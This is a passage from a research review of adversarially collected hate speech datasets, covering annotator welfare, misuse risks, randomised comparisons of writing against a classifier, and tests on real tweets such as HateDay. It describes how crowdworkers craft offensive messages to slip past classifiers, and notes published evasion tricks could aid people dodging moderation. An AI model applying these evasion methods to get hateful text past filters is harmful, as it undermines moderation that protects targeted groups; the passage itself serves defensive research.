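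Those small teams were not very diverse. All 20 annotators in the English project were under 40, 70% had a postgraduate degree and 60% were British. Six of the first seven German annotators were under 30, and all of them worked or studied at one university. They were meant to cover hate speech in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, but the researchers accept that they probably covered some countries better than others.

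Crowdsourcing draws on a wider pool of people but doesn't guarantee variety. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 78 came with no information about annotators' backgrounds, so it is often impossible to tell how diverse a crowd was. The Korean project *APEACH* did get varied topics from its crowdworkers.

Researchers face the same choice when they collect counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge hate. According to *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech* (2020), they can give crowdworkers brief instructions or ask staff of anti-hate organisations, who are trained to write such replies. More writers may not produce more varied writing if each has only a few minutes and knows little about the subject. But none of the three hate speech projects compared the variety of its annotators' texts with that of texts written by a crowd.

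### What the work asks of annotators

Labelling hate speech involves reading it and making a decision, while writing it involves thinking of what could degrade a group of people, putting it convincingly, seeing whether it fools the classifier and trying again. Annotators also read and check their colleagues' attempts. In the last two English rounds, they searched for real hate online, including on hateful forums. More than half of the 20 annotators had themselves been targets of online abuse, as had seven of the 11 people on the emoji team.

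None of the three projects published a survey of how the work affected its annotators. The nearest parallel is red-teaming, in which people try to provoke an AI system into producing harmful content. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red-teamers share many of the risks of social media content moderators, and face distinct ones because they role-play and help to create the distressing material. The same reasoning seems to apply to writing hate speech, but this analogy doesn't show how common or severe the harm is.

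Two surveys of people who worked on harmful text for language models gave very different results. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers repeatedly asked annotators of toxic text how the task affected them compared with similar work on harmless text. About 30% said it harmed their well-being "much more", and another 32% said "a bit more". For *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), people held and rated conversations with a chatbot, and they reported a worse effect than from similar tasks in only 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%).

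The second study's researchers found the gap surprising and warned that the tasks and annotators differed. Also, the first percentage is a share of people, based on each person's worst answer, while the second is a share of all completed surveys. One bad day is enough to count someone in the first figure, but it may be only one of that person's many answers in the second. This difference alone could explain some of the gap.

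In the chatbot study, one annotator said that merely being asked to consider a task could be upsetting, even with the option to skip it. The researchers also changed their instructions to acknowledge that the conversations might not reflect an annotator's own beliefs.

Evidence of serious harm comes mostly from content moderation, where people may see violent images and videos as well as hateful text. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderator with post-traumatic stress disorder. A single case shows that the harm is possible, but not how likely it is. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research linking constant exposure to hate speech with low self-esteem and symptoms of trauma. That research looked at how people experience hate speech. According to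 the paper, there was no known earlier study of how constant exposure affects the people who label it.

### Protecting annotators

The usual precautions against strain are simple. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey of counterspeech research, recommends explaining the social purpose of the research, limiting annotation to three hours a day, taking regular breaks and holding meetings where people can raise problems. It attributes these recommendations to 2019 guidance by Vidgen and colleagues. Kirk and colleagues held briefings and regular check-ins and provided mental health support. For *STEMTOX* (2025), a dataset of toxic memes, annotators received only 50 items a day and attended a daily 15-minute well-being session. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) adds that annotators should be able to opt out and that teams should share difficult material instead of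 leaving it to a few people.

The counterspeech survey goes further and calls simple precautions "enough to safeguard" annotators' mental health, which is more than the evidence supports. *When Testing AI Tests Us* summarises research on moderators that suggests some precautions matter more than others. In one study, moderators who talked to colleagues or whose employer offered mental health services were less distressed, but using the services was not significantly linked to lower distress. People may seek help because they are already struggling, so this doesn't show that the services fail. Many moderators also avoided the services, some because they feared traumatising the therapist.

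If talking to colleagues helps, trained teams have an advantage, because daily meetings and group chats are already part of the job. Crowdworkers may get only a warning, such as the notice at the start of the task in the information retrieval study, which said that the content could be disturbing. Workers paid per task also lose money when they take a break, and the moderators' experience suggests that insecure contracts make care harder to get. One contract moderator had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see a psychiatrist.

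Crowdsourcing spreads the exposure across more people, so a worker who edits ten texts sees less hateful material than someone who writes it for 12 weeks. None of these studies compared the two arrangements, so it is unclear which does less harm overall. Many projects don't discuss the matter. Wang and colleagues found that only nine of the papers in their survey addressed the well-being of annotators, participants or researchers.

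### Could the data help people who spread hate?

Adversarial datasets contain texts that got past a classifier, so publishing one could show people how to avoid moderation. Someone could also use the hateful examples to train a model to generate hate speech. Vidgen and colleagues judged both risks small, arguing that their dataset revealed only weaknesses that earlier research had already described, and that it was too small and too limited in content to train a powerful generator. Goldzycher and colleagues make a similar argument about evasion and add that a public dataset lets moderation teams train against the same tricks. They also acknowledge that a government could adapt hate speech detection for surveillance or censorship.

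The argument about size is weaker now than it was in 2021. A dataset of 41,000 short texts could not have produced a fluent text generator by itself then, but today anyone can download a model that already writes well, and a few thousand examples may be enough to change what it writes. Someone with such a model has less need for the dataset, though, so publishing it may still add little risk. The risk of evasion depends more on whether companies retrain their classifiers, because a published trick is most useful against a system that nobody has updated.

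Wang and colleagues found 11 papers that considered misuse, most of which concluded that the benefits outweighed the harm. Four teams withheld their datasets because of the risk, and three others set conditions on their use. Withholding a dataset makes it harder for outsiders to misuse, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the labels or training a better classifier on it.

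## Does writing against a model work better than writing without one?

The English, emoji and German projects all produced better classifiers by at least some measures, but comparing classifiers before and after retraining can't show whether writing against a model caused the improvement. The retrained classifiers also learned from thousands of extra texts, written by people who shared one definition of hate speech and often worked from lists of known weaknesses. The classifiers might have improved just as much if the same people had written the same number of texts without seeing how any model responded.

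To answer this question, a study needs to compare people who write against a model with a second group who write without one. It should also test the classifiers on texts that neither group wrote, because a classifier usually does best on the kind of text it was trained on. None of the three hate speech projects had the second group, but studies of three related tasks did: detecting offensive language in general, answering questions about a passage, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

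### Offensive messages from crowdworkers

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) started with a BERT classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked crowdworkers to write messages that would not be OK in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. Workers in the adversarial group earned a point for each offensive message that the classifier marked as safe, up to five points, with two attempts at each. The points had no cash value.

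The team retrained the classifier after every 1,000 successful messages, and workers in the next round had to fool both the original and the latest version. For the standard group, the team asked for offensive messages, with no model to fool. Each method produced 3,000 messages.

The adversarial workers' average score fell from 4.56 points in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. In the later rounds they had to fool two classifiers instead of one, but this explains almost none of the drop, because under 1% of the later messages fooled the latest classifier but not the original. The classifier had become harder to fool: 83% of the third-round messages fooled the original, while 19% fooled the retrained one. But nobody tried to fool a classifier trained on the standard messages, so the scores don't show which method produces a classifier that is harder to fool.

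The adversarial messages contained less profanity and more negation than the standard ones. About 18% of standard messages contained a word from a list of common obscenities, compared with 2.6% of adversarial messages in the first round and 1.2% in the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of standard messages and, by the third round, in 9.8% of adversarial ones.

The researchers also had people label 100 standard messages and 100 from the first adversarial round without knowing which were which:

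| Feature | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Targets a protected group | 16% | 25% |
| Bullying | 60% | 28% |

The samples are small, so some of these differences could be due to chance, but the falls in profanity and bullying are too large for that. Workers who had to get past a classifier used fewer plain insults. The paper doesn't mention assigning workers to the two methods at random, so some of the difference may come from differences between the two groups of workers. Half of the adversarial tasks also came with a topic, such as bowling or Gouda cheese, and it is unclear whether the standard tasks did.

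### Scores of zero by design

The team trained a separate classifier on each set of messages plus the Wikipedia comments. The table gives F1 scores for the offensive class, out of 100.

| Test texts | Original classifier | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Standard messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
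| Adversarial messages, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial messages, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| All adversarial messages | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The zeros result from how the team chose the messages. It kept an adversarial message only if the original classifier had marked it as safe, so on a test made of these messages that classifier catches no offensive ones, and its recall and F1 are both 0. Each retrained classifier also scores 0 on messages from the round in which workers attacked it. For example, the classifier retrained after the first round scores 0 on the second round's messages but 32.1 on the third's.

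The rise from 0 to 67.6 overstates the benefit of writing against a model, because training on standard messages, which nobody wrote to fool a model, also raised the score to 41.8. The relevant difference is the remaining gain of about 26 points.

Part of that difference arises because the adversarially trained classifier had learned from messages collected in the same way as the test messages. The standard classifier had the same advantage on the standard messages, yet it scored only 4 points higher there. The adversarially trained classifier still handled ordinary offensive messages fairly well, but the standard one did badly against people trying to get past it.

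On the Wikipedia comments, the adversarially trained classifier scored 5 points lower than the original because of false positives. It caught 86% of the offensive comments, compared with 82% for the standard classifier, but its precision was 71%, compared with 82%. It therefore wrongly flagged nearly twice as many harmless comments as the standard classifier.

A likely reason is that workers wrote only offensive messages. The harmless training examples came from small talk between strangers about their hobbies, so the classifier was trained on many offensive messages without swearing but few harmless ones that resembled them. Hate speech projects can largely avoid this by also asking for harmless texts, as the English, emoji and German teams did.

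### Offensive only in context

Dinan and colleagues then had workers continue conversations with offensive replies in an extra round. For example, when one speaker said they loved reading, a worker answered that reading the menu didn't count. That reply is harmless by itself, and the target model had been trained only on single messages. The workers' average score rose from 1.6 back to 2.89.

The team collected 3,000 such replies and trained new classifiers on them. A BERT model scored an F1 of 66.4 when given the conversation as well as the reply, and 59.0 when given only the reply. This shows that context matters, but the round had no standard group, so it did not test whether writing against a target model helps. A follow-up, *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), changed the task again by having workers try to draw offensive replies out of a chatbot instead of getting their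 own past a classifier.

### Question answering with random assignment

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to three groups. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool ELECTRA (a later model of similar size), and the third had no model. Each worker saw the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, wrote five questions about it and marked the answers in the text. All the groups saw the same passages and earned 75 cents per set of questions. Workers in the adversarial groups earned another 15 cents for each question that their model got wrong, so they could double their pay. The project took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

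The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If two of the five adversarial questions about a passage had fooled BERT, they put those two in the first set. They put two questions drawn at random from the same five in the second set, and two of the standard group's questions about that passage in the third. Comparing the first two sets tests whether questions that fooled the model are better training data than questions written to fool it, regardless of whether they succeeded.

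The table shows a RoBERTa model's scores after training on each set. Each score is the percentage of answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over the test sets. Other researchers had collected the three adversarial test sets earlier.

| Training questions | Three adversarial test sets | 12 other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| Adversarial, drawn at random | 33.5 | 42.6 |
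| Standard | 24.3 | 43.9 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests by about 9 points but worsened them on most other tests. BERT's gains on the adversarial tests were small and inconsistent, and it did significantly better with standard questions than with adversarial ones on nine of the 12 other datasets.

The clearest exception was DROP, a dataset that its creators had also collected adversarially. RoBERTa scored 38.1 on it after training on random adversarial questions and 24.4 after training on standard ones. Without DROP, the average score after training on random adversarial questions would be 2.6 points lower than after training on standard ones, instead of 1.3.

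Most of the damage came from discarding the questions that had failed to fool the model. Workers learned which kinds of questions BERT answered well and stopped asking them, and keeping only the questions that fooled it skewed the mix further. In validation sets of 1,130 questions, the number asking "when" was 148 in the standard set, 103 in the random adversarial set and 50 in the set that fooled BERT. Despite instructions not to, a few workers wrote puzzles, such as asking for the number one digit less than the largest number in the passage. Such a set gives a model few ordinary questions to learn from.

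Dinan and colleagues trained their classifier only on successful attacks, which may have contributed to its drop in performance on other texts. The English hate speech project also kept failed attempts.

Hate speech teams usually add new texts to existing data, and Kaushik and colleagues tested that too. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the 12 other datasets when trained on 23,100 existing questions alone. Adding the standard questions raised this to 47.7 and adding the random adversarial ones raised it to 47.0, but adding only the questions that had fooled BERT lowered it to 42.2. Once a model has a reasonable amount of ordinary data, it matters much less whether new examples are written against a model, as long as the team keeps the attempts that didn't fool it.

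### A second randomised study with the opposite result

Bartolo and colleagues also included a standard group and an unassisted adversarial group in their experiment on language-model suggestions, again with random assignment. With 2,000 training questions from each group, the model trained on adversarial questions scored higher on every one of the same 12 datasets, by an average of 6.8 F1 points. Two datasets, DROP and SearchQA, account for 43% of the total gain, but the average gain on the other ten is still 4.7 points.

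The target model in the second study was much stronger than in the first, and workers fooled it so rarely that almost all the adversarial training questions were failed attempts. The benefit must therefore have come from how people write when they are trying to fool a model. On this point the second study agrees with Kaushik and colleagues, who found that trying to fool the model matters more than succeeding.

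One study found a small loss and the other a sizeable gain. The amount of data may have contributed to the difference, since Bartolo and colleagues note that the benefits of adversarial collection tend to be larger when training sets are small. When they added 2,000 older questions to each set, the gap narrowed from 6.8 points to 4.0.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested the effect of collecting data for much longer. They chose ten paragraphs from old books, and crowdworkers wrote sentences that either followed from a paragraph or did not. One group worked without a model, another tried to fool the same model throughout, and a third tried to fool a model that the team retrained after every round. Each group wrote 550 sentences a round for 20 rounds, and no worker could join more than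 one group. Other workers checked the labels, and the team dropped any sentence whose label these workers did not largely agree on.

For the main test, the researchers and five invited specialists wrote about 1,000 sentences on the same paragraphs, without a model to fool. The test therefore favoured neither method, which makes it fairer than the adversarial tests in the earlier studies.

Standard data gave the best results for the first four rounds and then levelled off, while data written to fool a model kept improving the classifier. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on attacks against the retrained model was 84.4% accurate, compared with 93.2% for people. It made 26% fewer errors than the classifier trained on standard data, whose accuracy must have been about 79%. Attacks on the unchanging model produced results between the two, still significantly better than standard data.

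The advantage partly carried over to a different model. ALBERT, another relative of BERT, reached 85.8% with the data from the retrained target and 83.1% with the standard data, so it made about 16% fewer errors with the data from the retrained target.

The adversarial sentences were longer, used more varied words and contained fewer clues to the label. A classifier given only the new sentence, without the paragraph, guessed the label correctly 75% of the time for standard data and 70% for adversarial data. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a few varied, difficult examples are hard to learn from, but that a large number of them covers more of what a classifier needs to learn.

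An adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one because it took longer to write and check. For a team that can afford only a few rounds, standard data was both cheaper and better in this study. The higher price matters less with a larger budget, because standard data eventually stopped helping much, and buying twice as much of it would probably not have matched the results from adversarial data.

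The extra spending produced no measurable improvement outside the ten paragraphs. On two existing inference datasets, the classifiers from all three groups performed about as well as each other and the model they started from.

### Does a longer run explain the disagreement?

Wallace and colleagues suspected that the earlier question-answering study found losses because it ran for only one round. Their own results partly support this, since standard data was also ahead at the start of their 20-round experiment. But the earlier study had more training examples in total, 11,300 against about 6,900. Its examples covered 3,412 passages, at about three per passage, whereas the 20-round study had nearly 700 per paragraph. A "long run" here means covering a small area thoroughly, which a team writing about a broad subject could fail to do even after months.

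The two studies also disagree less than they appear to, because they tested on different kinds of data. The 26% reduction in errors was on new sentences about the same paragraphs the workers had written about, while the losses in question answering were on outside datasets. The 20-round study found no benefit on outside texts either. Bartolo and colleagues found a clear gain on outside datasets from a single round of 2,000 questions, so the length of the run can't explain their result.

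More rounds may not always help, even in principle. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealised version of the loop. It assumes that a team can always train a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on its current training data, that annotators then find all the classifier's mistakes, and that the final system takes a majority vote of the classifiers from every round. If the starting data resembles the texts of interest, three rounds reduce the error to roughly ε², ignoring a constant factor. With ε at 10%, that is about 1%.

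After that, further rounds are not guaranteed to reduce the error. Shirali and colleagues proved that in some cases the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds the team runs, because each new classifier can get examples wrong that earlier ones got right. This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that progress always stalls after three rounds. In their simulations on an image dataset and an inference dataset, the error also stopped falling before it reached zero. The English project's scores stopped rising after about three rounds and the emoji project's after one, though both results have other possible explanations.

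Disputed labels make the problem worse. Suppose people disagree so much about 5% of texts that the labels are effectively random, and a classifier mislabels 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 texts, the classifier gets about 250 of the 500 disputed ones wrong, because nothing can predict a random label, and 190 of the 9,500 clear ones. If annotators collect these errors, about 57% will be disputed texts. Retraining can reduce the errors on clear texts but not on disputed ones, so the disputed share grows with each round. Shirali and colleagues proved that disputed texts can come to make up a substantial part of the training data, and that the classifier may then do worse on clear cases.

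### What carries over to hate speech

Disputed labels are a bigger problem for hate speech than for the other tasks. The answer to a factual question is usually in the passage, while trained annotators in the last English round would have disagreed on roughly a quarter of the harder texts. Wallace and colleagues could drop sentences without broad agreement, which removed 37% of their adversarial data and 30% of their standard data, including malformed sentences. Hate speech teams more often ask an expert to decide and keep the text. That preserves subtle examples, but it also keeps the texts that should cause problems according to the theory.

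The gains on adversarial tests, however, matter more in moderation than in question answering, because some people reword hateful posts to get them past a filter, while hardly anyone phrases a question to confuse the system that answers it. A company worried about those people has good reason to prefer the classifier that scored 67.6 over the one that scored 41.8. A researcher who wants to measure how much hate speech a site contains may care more about the additional false positives.

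The advice to keep failed attempts and mix them with ordinary data should also transfer, since it follows from how classifiers learn rather than from anything specific to questions. How much writing against a model would help is much less certain. All of these comparisons relied on crowdworkers, who have little reason to go beyond the first insult or question they think of unless a model rejects it. A trained annotator with a list of 22 difficult categories already has a reason, so a target model may help less. It could also help more, if people who attack a model for weeks learn to find weaknesses that nobody had listed. The classifiers were also small by current standards, and a newer model that already handles negation and figurative language may gain less from either kind of writing.

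Measuring the difference for hate speech would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to write with or without a target model, and nobody appears to have published one. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on human-written attacks from the English project and tested them on a later round. They measured AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen hateful text a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Adding machine-generated imitations of the attacks raised AUC from 0.77 to 0.79. This experiment compares two ways of using adversarial data, so it can't show whether texts written without a model would have worked as well. The English project's texts are still used as a test set, including in the October 2026 comparison by Paschalides and colleagues, but there is no matching set of texts that the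 same annotators wrote without a model.

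## Do the gains hold on real posts?

Researchers who report that a classifier improved on "unseen" content may have tested it on any of four kinds of text:

- New texts by the same annotators. The classifier has not trained on these sentences, but it has trained on others by the same people, who followed the same guidelines. The English, emoji and German projects all ran this test.
- Texts by new annotators. These reveal whether the classifier has merely learned how a few people write. Vidgen and colleagues used new annotators for about half of each test set, while Goldzycher and colleagues split their texts at random.
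- Constructed test suites. All three projects used a version of HateCheck, which can expose known weaknesses but says little about everyday posts.
- Posts from real platforms. Neither the English nor the emoji project reported a score on these. The German team used held-out tweets and newspaper comments, on which macro F1 fell slightly, but they came from the same datasets as the model's starting data.

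So none of the three teams tested its classifier on real posts from a source that was new to the classifier. Other researchers have since run that test on the English and German models, which are public.

### Training on one dataset, testing on another

Paschalides and colleagues trained three versions of their classifier. The one that did so badly on HateCheck was trained on the Measuring Hate Speech comments. They trained another on the English project's adversarial dataset and the third on HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and the lightly moderated network Gab. They tested each version on the other two datasets and on HateCheck. Each version scored a macro F1 of 0.80 to 0.82 on held-out texts from its own dataset.

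| Training data | Score on adversarial texts | Score on HateCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial texts | 0.803 | 0.845 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.429 | 0.273 |
| HateXplain | 0.461 | 0.334 |

Transfer worked well only from adversarial texts to HateCheck. No model, including the one trained on adversarial texts, transferred well to real posts from another dataset. The datasets differ in their definitions, sources and annotators, so the drops can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Some of the failures may also come from how readily a model flags any text as hateful. A program that labelled every HateCheck case harmless would score 0.24, close to the 0.273 in the table.

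A mixture of real-post datasets is a fairer comparison for adversarial data than a single dataset, because a team that prefers real posts can combine several. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) pooled 13 datasets, none of them collected adversarially, into 83,230 tweets. Their best model averaged a macro F1 of 70.7 out of 100 across the datasets' test sets when trained on the whole pool, and 61.0 when trained on the best single dataset.

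Much of that gap arises because the pool includes training tweets from every dataset in the average, but variety seems to help too. Trained on only 1,146 tweets from across the pool, the model averaged 64.0, three points more than with the same number from the best single dataset.

A test outside all 13 datasets used tweets collected from two awareness days in 2022, one for women's rights and one against homophobia and transphobia. The model trained on the small mixture, which had equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets, scored 70.6, while the model trained on the whole pool scored 63.7. The three other neural models tested showed the same pattern. But only 20 of the 171 test tweets were hateful, so a handful of decisions could change the result.

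*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the public classifier from the English project with one trained on the same 13 datasets of tweets. The table gives F1 for the hateful class, out of 100.

| Test data | English project's classifier | Classifier trained on 13 datasets | Overlap with training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 72.4 | 71.7 | Second classifier |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 66.7 | 68.8 | Second classifier |
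| Davidson tweets | 82.3 | 90.8 | Both |
| Hate on newer topics | 63.2 | 61.1 | None known |

The second classifier had trained on posts from the first three datasets, but the English project's classifier still did slightly better on HateXplain. It also did better on the newer topics, by a wide margin on mask-wearing, the 2021 Capitol riot and the war in Ukraine, though it did worse on vaccines, ageism and anti-Asian hate. Adding adversarial texts therefore doesn't seem to have made the classifier unusually bad at other people's datasets.

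These scores are probably higher than either classifier would get in practice. On datasets with a separate label for offensive posts, Zhang and colleagues removed those posts before testing, which left out the harmless posts that look most like hate.

The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the adversarial texts, because the English classifier was trained on nearly half a million scraped texts too. Isolating it requires comparing the same model trained with and without the adversarial texts. Di Bonaventura and colleagues did this on Reddit posts and found no gain in macro F1. The German model lost a little on web posts, while Sen and colleagues found that edited texts added three points on tweets from another dataset. The measured effect on real posts therefore ranges from a slight loss to a small gain, compared with gains of about 20 points or more on texts that people wrote for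 the purpose. Dinan and colleagues and Kaushik and colleagues also found losses on ordinary test data in related tasks.

### When hateful posts are rare

Datasets of real posts still differ from a social media feed in one important way. Hateful posts make up 24% of the Measuring Hate Speech test set and 31% of the HateXplain one, while on Twitter the figure is around 1% or less. Precision depends on this share. If a classifier has recall r and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless texts, then at prevalence p:

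precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Take a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and apply it to 100,000 texts:

| Hateful texts | Hateful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54%, as in the English project's dataset | 48,600 | 2,300 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.29% | 261 | 4,986 | 5% |

The classifier distinguishes hateful from harmless texts equally well in every row. At 1% prevalence, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.9% for half of the flagged posts to be hateful.

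Current language models would also have low precision on sites where hateful posts are rare. On HateXplain, Paschalides and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. That implies a false positive rate of about 44%. If that rate held on a site where 1% of posts were hateful, about 2% of the flagged posts would be hateful.

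A false positive rate measured on these datasets almost certainly wouldn't hold on a real site, because the harmless posts there are different. HateXplain found posts by searching for hateful words, so many of its harmless posts are offensive. Annotators in adversarial projects deliberately write harmless texts that look hateful. Most real posts are about everyday topics such as food or football and are much easier to classify. The false positive rate on real posts therefore has to be measured on a random sample of them.

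### HateDay

Tonneau and colleagues built the HateDay dataset for this purpose. They took all the tweets from 21 September 2022, about 375 million, removed retweets, and drew 20,000 at random for each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and each of four countries where people tweet mainly in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States). Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority decided. The original collectors had saved the tweets ten minutes after posting, which left Twitter little time to remove any.

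The researchers ran classifiers that were public in August 2024 and measured their average precision. To calculate it, one sorts the tweets from highest to lowest score, computes the precision of the list down to each hateful tweet, and averages the results. A perfect ordering gives 100%, and a random one gives roughly the percentage of tweets that are hateful.

Average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets, averaged over models and languages. The drop exaggerates how much worse the classifiers performed, because a random ordering would score about 69% on HateCheck and under 1% on the tweets. Still, 9.4% is far too low for a system that removes posts automatically.

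The test included the English project's fourth target model and the public model from the German project. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|
| *English* | | |
| Fourth target model | 98.7% | 4.2% (2.0–6.4) |
| BERTweet, a model built from tweets | 82.2% | 9.0% (5.1–12.9) |
| BERT trained on HateXplain | 74.3% | 2.5% (1.5–3.5) |
| Perspective | 95.1% | 10.1% (6.6–13.6) |
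| *German* | | |
| German project's model | 97.2% | 19.3% (14.3–24.3) |
| Best other open model | 82.1% | 8.5% (5.9–11.1) |
| Perspective | 96.0% | 18.8% (14.4–23.2) |

The English project's model had a near-perfect HateCheck score, the best of the six English classifiers, but came fourth on random tweets. Its exact rank is uncertain because only about 80 of the 20,000 English tweets were hateful. Still, its HateCheck score clearly did not predict its performance on Twitter. It did no better on the American sample, at 3.1%.

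The German result is much more encouraging for adversarial collection. The project's model scored more than twice as high as any other open German model and about the same as Perspective. It is probably also larger than most of the other open models, so the adversarial texts may not explain all of its lead over them.

Part of the gap between the two models comes from the measure. A high average precision is easier to reach when more of the tweets are hateful, and 1.0% of the German tweets were, compared with only 0.4% of the English ones. The starting data may also have contributed, though nobody has tested this. The English model first learned from datasets that mixed hate with text that was only toxic, while the German team chose datasets whose labels fitted its definition of hate. A model that has learned to treat rudeness as hate will do badly on Twitter, where rudeness is much more common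 than hate.

HateDay's broader definition of hate also lowers the scores. Attacks on political groups make up 66% of the hate in the German sample, but neither project treated political groups as protected, so a model that followed its project's definition perfectly would miss these tweets. The difference in definitions can't by itself explain the English model's low scores, because it affected the German model too.

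### What can a different threshold repair?

Whoever runs a classifier sets its threshold, the score a text must reach to be flagged. The default is usually 0.5. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but makes the classifier miss more hate.

This can correct for a difference in prevalence. Suppose a model has learned from data that were 54% hateful, and that its scores are accurate probabilities for such data. If hateful and harmless texts look the same on the new site and only their proportions differ, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

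new odds = old odds × (odds of hate on the site / odds of hate in the training data)

The odds of hate are 54 to 46 in the training data and 1 to 99 on a site with 1% prevalence, so the correction divides the odds for every text by about 116. A text that scores 0.9 has 9 to 1 odds of being hateful in the training data but only about a 7% chance on the site. It would need a score of about 0.991 to have an even chance. The team can move the threshold there without retraining the classifier.

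Adjusting the threshold can also help in less clear-cut cases. Paschalides and colleagues tested this on three models that score a fixed list of possible answers, and used 200 labelled texts from each dataset to choose the threshold. Macro F1 for one model, Laya, rose from 0.733 to 0.795 on HateXplain but hardly changed on the Measuring Hate Speech comments. Another model lost a point on those comments.

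A random sample of 200 posts from a real site would be too small to test a classifier. If 1% of posts were hateful, the sample would contain about two hateful posts, and a team would have to label about 10,000 posts to find 100. The team could estimate precision with fewer labels by checking only posts the classifier had flagged, but this wouldn't show how much hate the classifier was missing.

Changing the threshold also leaves the order of the scores unchanged. If an insult to a referee scores 0.97 and a subtle attack on immigrants scores 0.60, any threshold low enough to catch the attack will flag the insult too. Such misordering was a large part of the problem on HateDay. Among the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful, and in English, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones at the very top of the list. Tonneau and colleagues suggest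 this happens because offensive and hateful tweets share swear words.

Average precision takes every threshold into account, so choosing a better threshold can't raise a low score. The best classifier didn't reach 50% precision and 50% recall at the same time in any of the 12 samples. Its highest F1 was 47%, on the Indian tweets.

Companies can instead set a low threshold and have people check whatever the classifier flags. The share of all posts they must review is:

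share to review = recall × prevalence / precision

Moderators using the best public classifiers would have to review at least 10% of a day's tweets to catch more than 80% of the hate in HateDay. That is about 19,300 tweets for Kenya and 5.1 million for English. If the classifier caught 80% of the hate, at most around 3% of the English tweets they reviewed would be hateful. If they reviewed only 1% of tweets, they would find 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. *NaijaHate* estimates that moderating 60% of the hate on Nigerian Twitter would require reviewing about 10,000 flagged tweets a day. Large companies may need to review fewer posts because they have private models and can also use account histories and user reports.

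### Rare cases and ordinary posts

These results support two views of adversarial data. The more favourable view is that it is worth collecting because it differs from ordinary posts. If a particular form of threat made up 1% of hateful English tweets, HateDay's English sample would contain about one example, and a team would have to label around 2.5 million random tweets to find 100. A classifier that missed all such threats would lose only one percentage point of recall, yet the people threatened might suffer more than the targets of a common insult.

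Random samples of past posts also can't include tricks that people have not yet needed. If one person finds a rare wording that the classifier misses, it can become common as others copy it because it works.

HateDay provides some support for this view. Among neutral tweets with high hate scores, Tonneau and colleagues found many that quoted or mentioned hate speech, and several that would have been hateful with a few letters changed. Annotators write these kinds of harmless text in adversarial projects and contrast pairs. But many of the other high-scoring tweets were replies whose meaning depended on a conversation the classifier had not been given, and more single-sentence examples won't fix that.

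A less favourable view is that annotators' examples prepare a classifier for texts that moderators rarely see. In HateDay, offensive tweets outnumber hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. Adversarial datasets include swearing and personal insults, but far fewer of them relative to hateful texts.

The targets differ as well. The groups attacked most often in the English project's dataset are Black people, women, Jewish people and Muslims, while attacks on political groups were among the most common kinds of hate in the English tweets. This mismatch may matter a great deal, because across languages and countries, classifiers did better where research datasets covered roughly the same targets as real hate (a correlation of 0.76), whereas the number of labelled texts was not significantly related to performance. There are only 12 samples, and places with well-matched datasets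 may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that adding thousands of examples about the wrong targets would help little.

How much each view matters depends partly on which posts the classifier checks. A company may run it only on posts that users have reported. If 10% of those are hateful, the invented classifier with 15% precision on the whole site would have 67% precision on the reported posts, provided its error rates stayed the same.

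A team can also train on both kinds of data, as the German project did, but nobody has tested how much of its model's success on HateDay came from the mixture.

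## Can language models write the examples, and do they still misjudge them?

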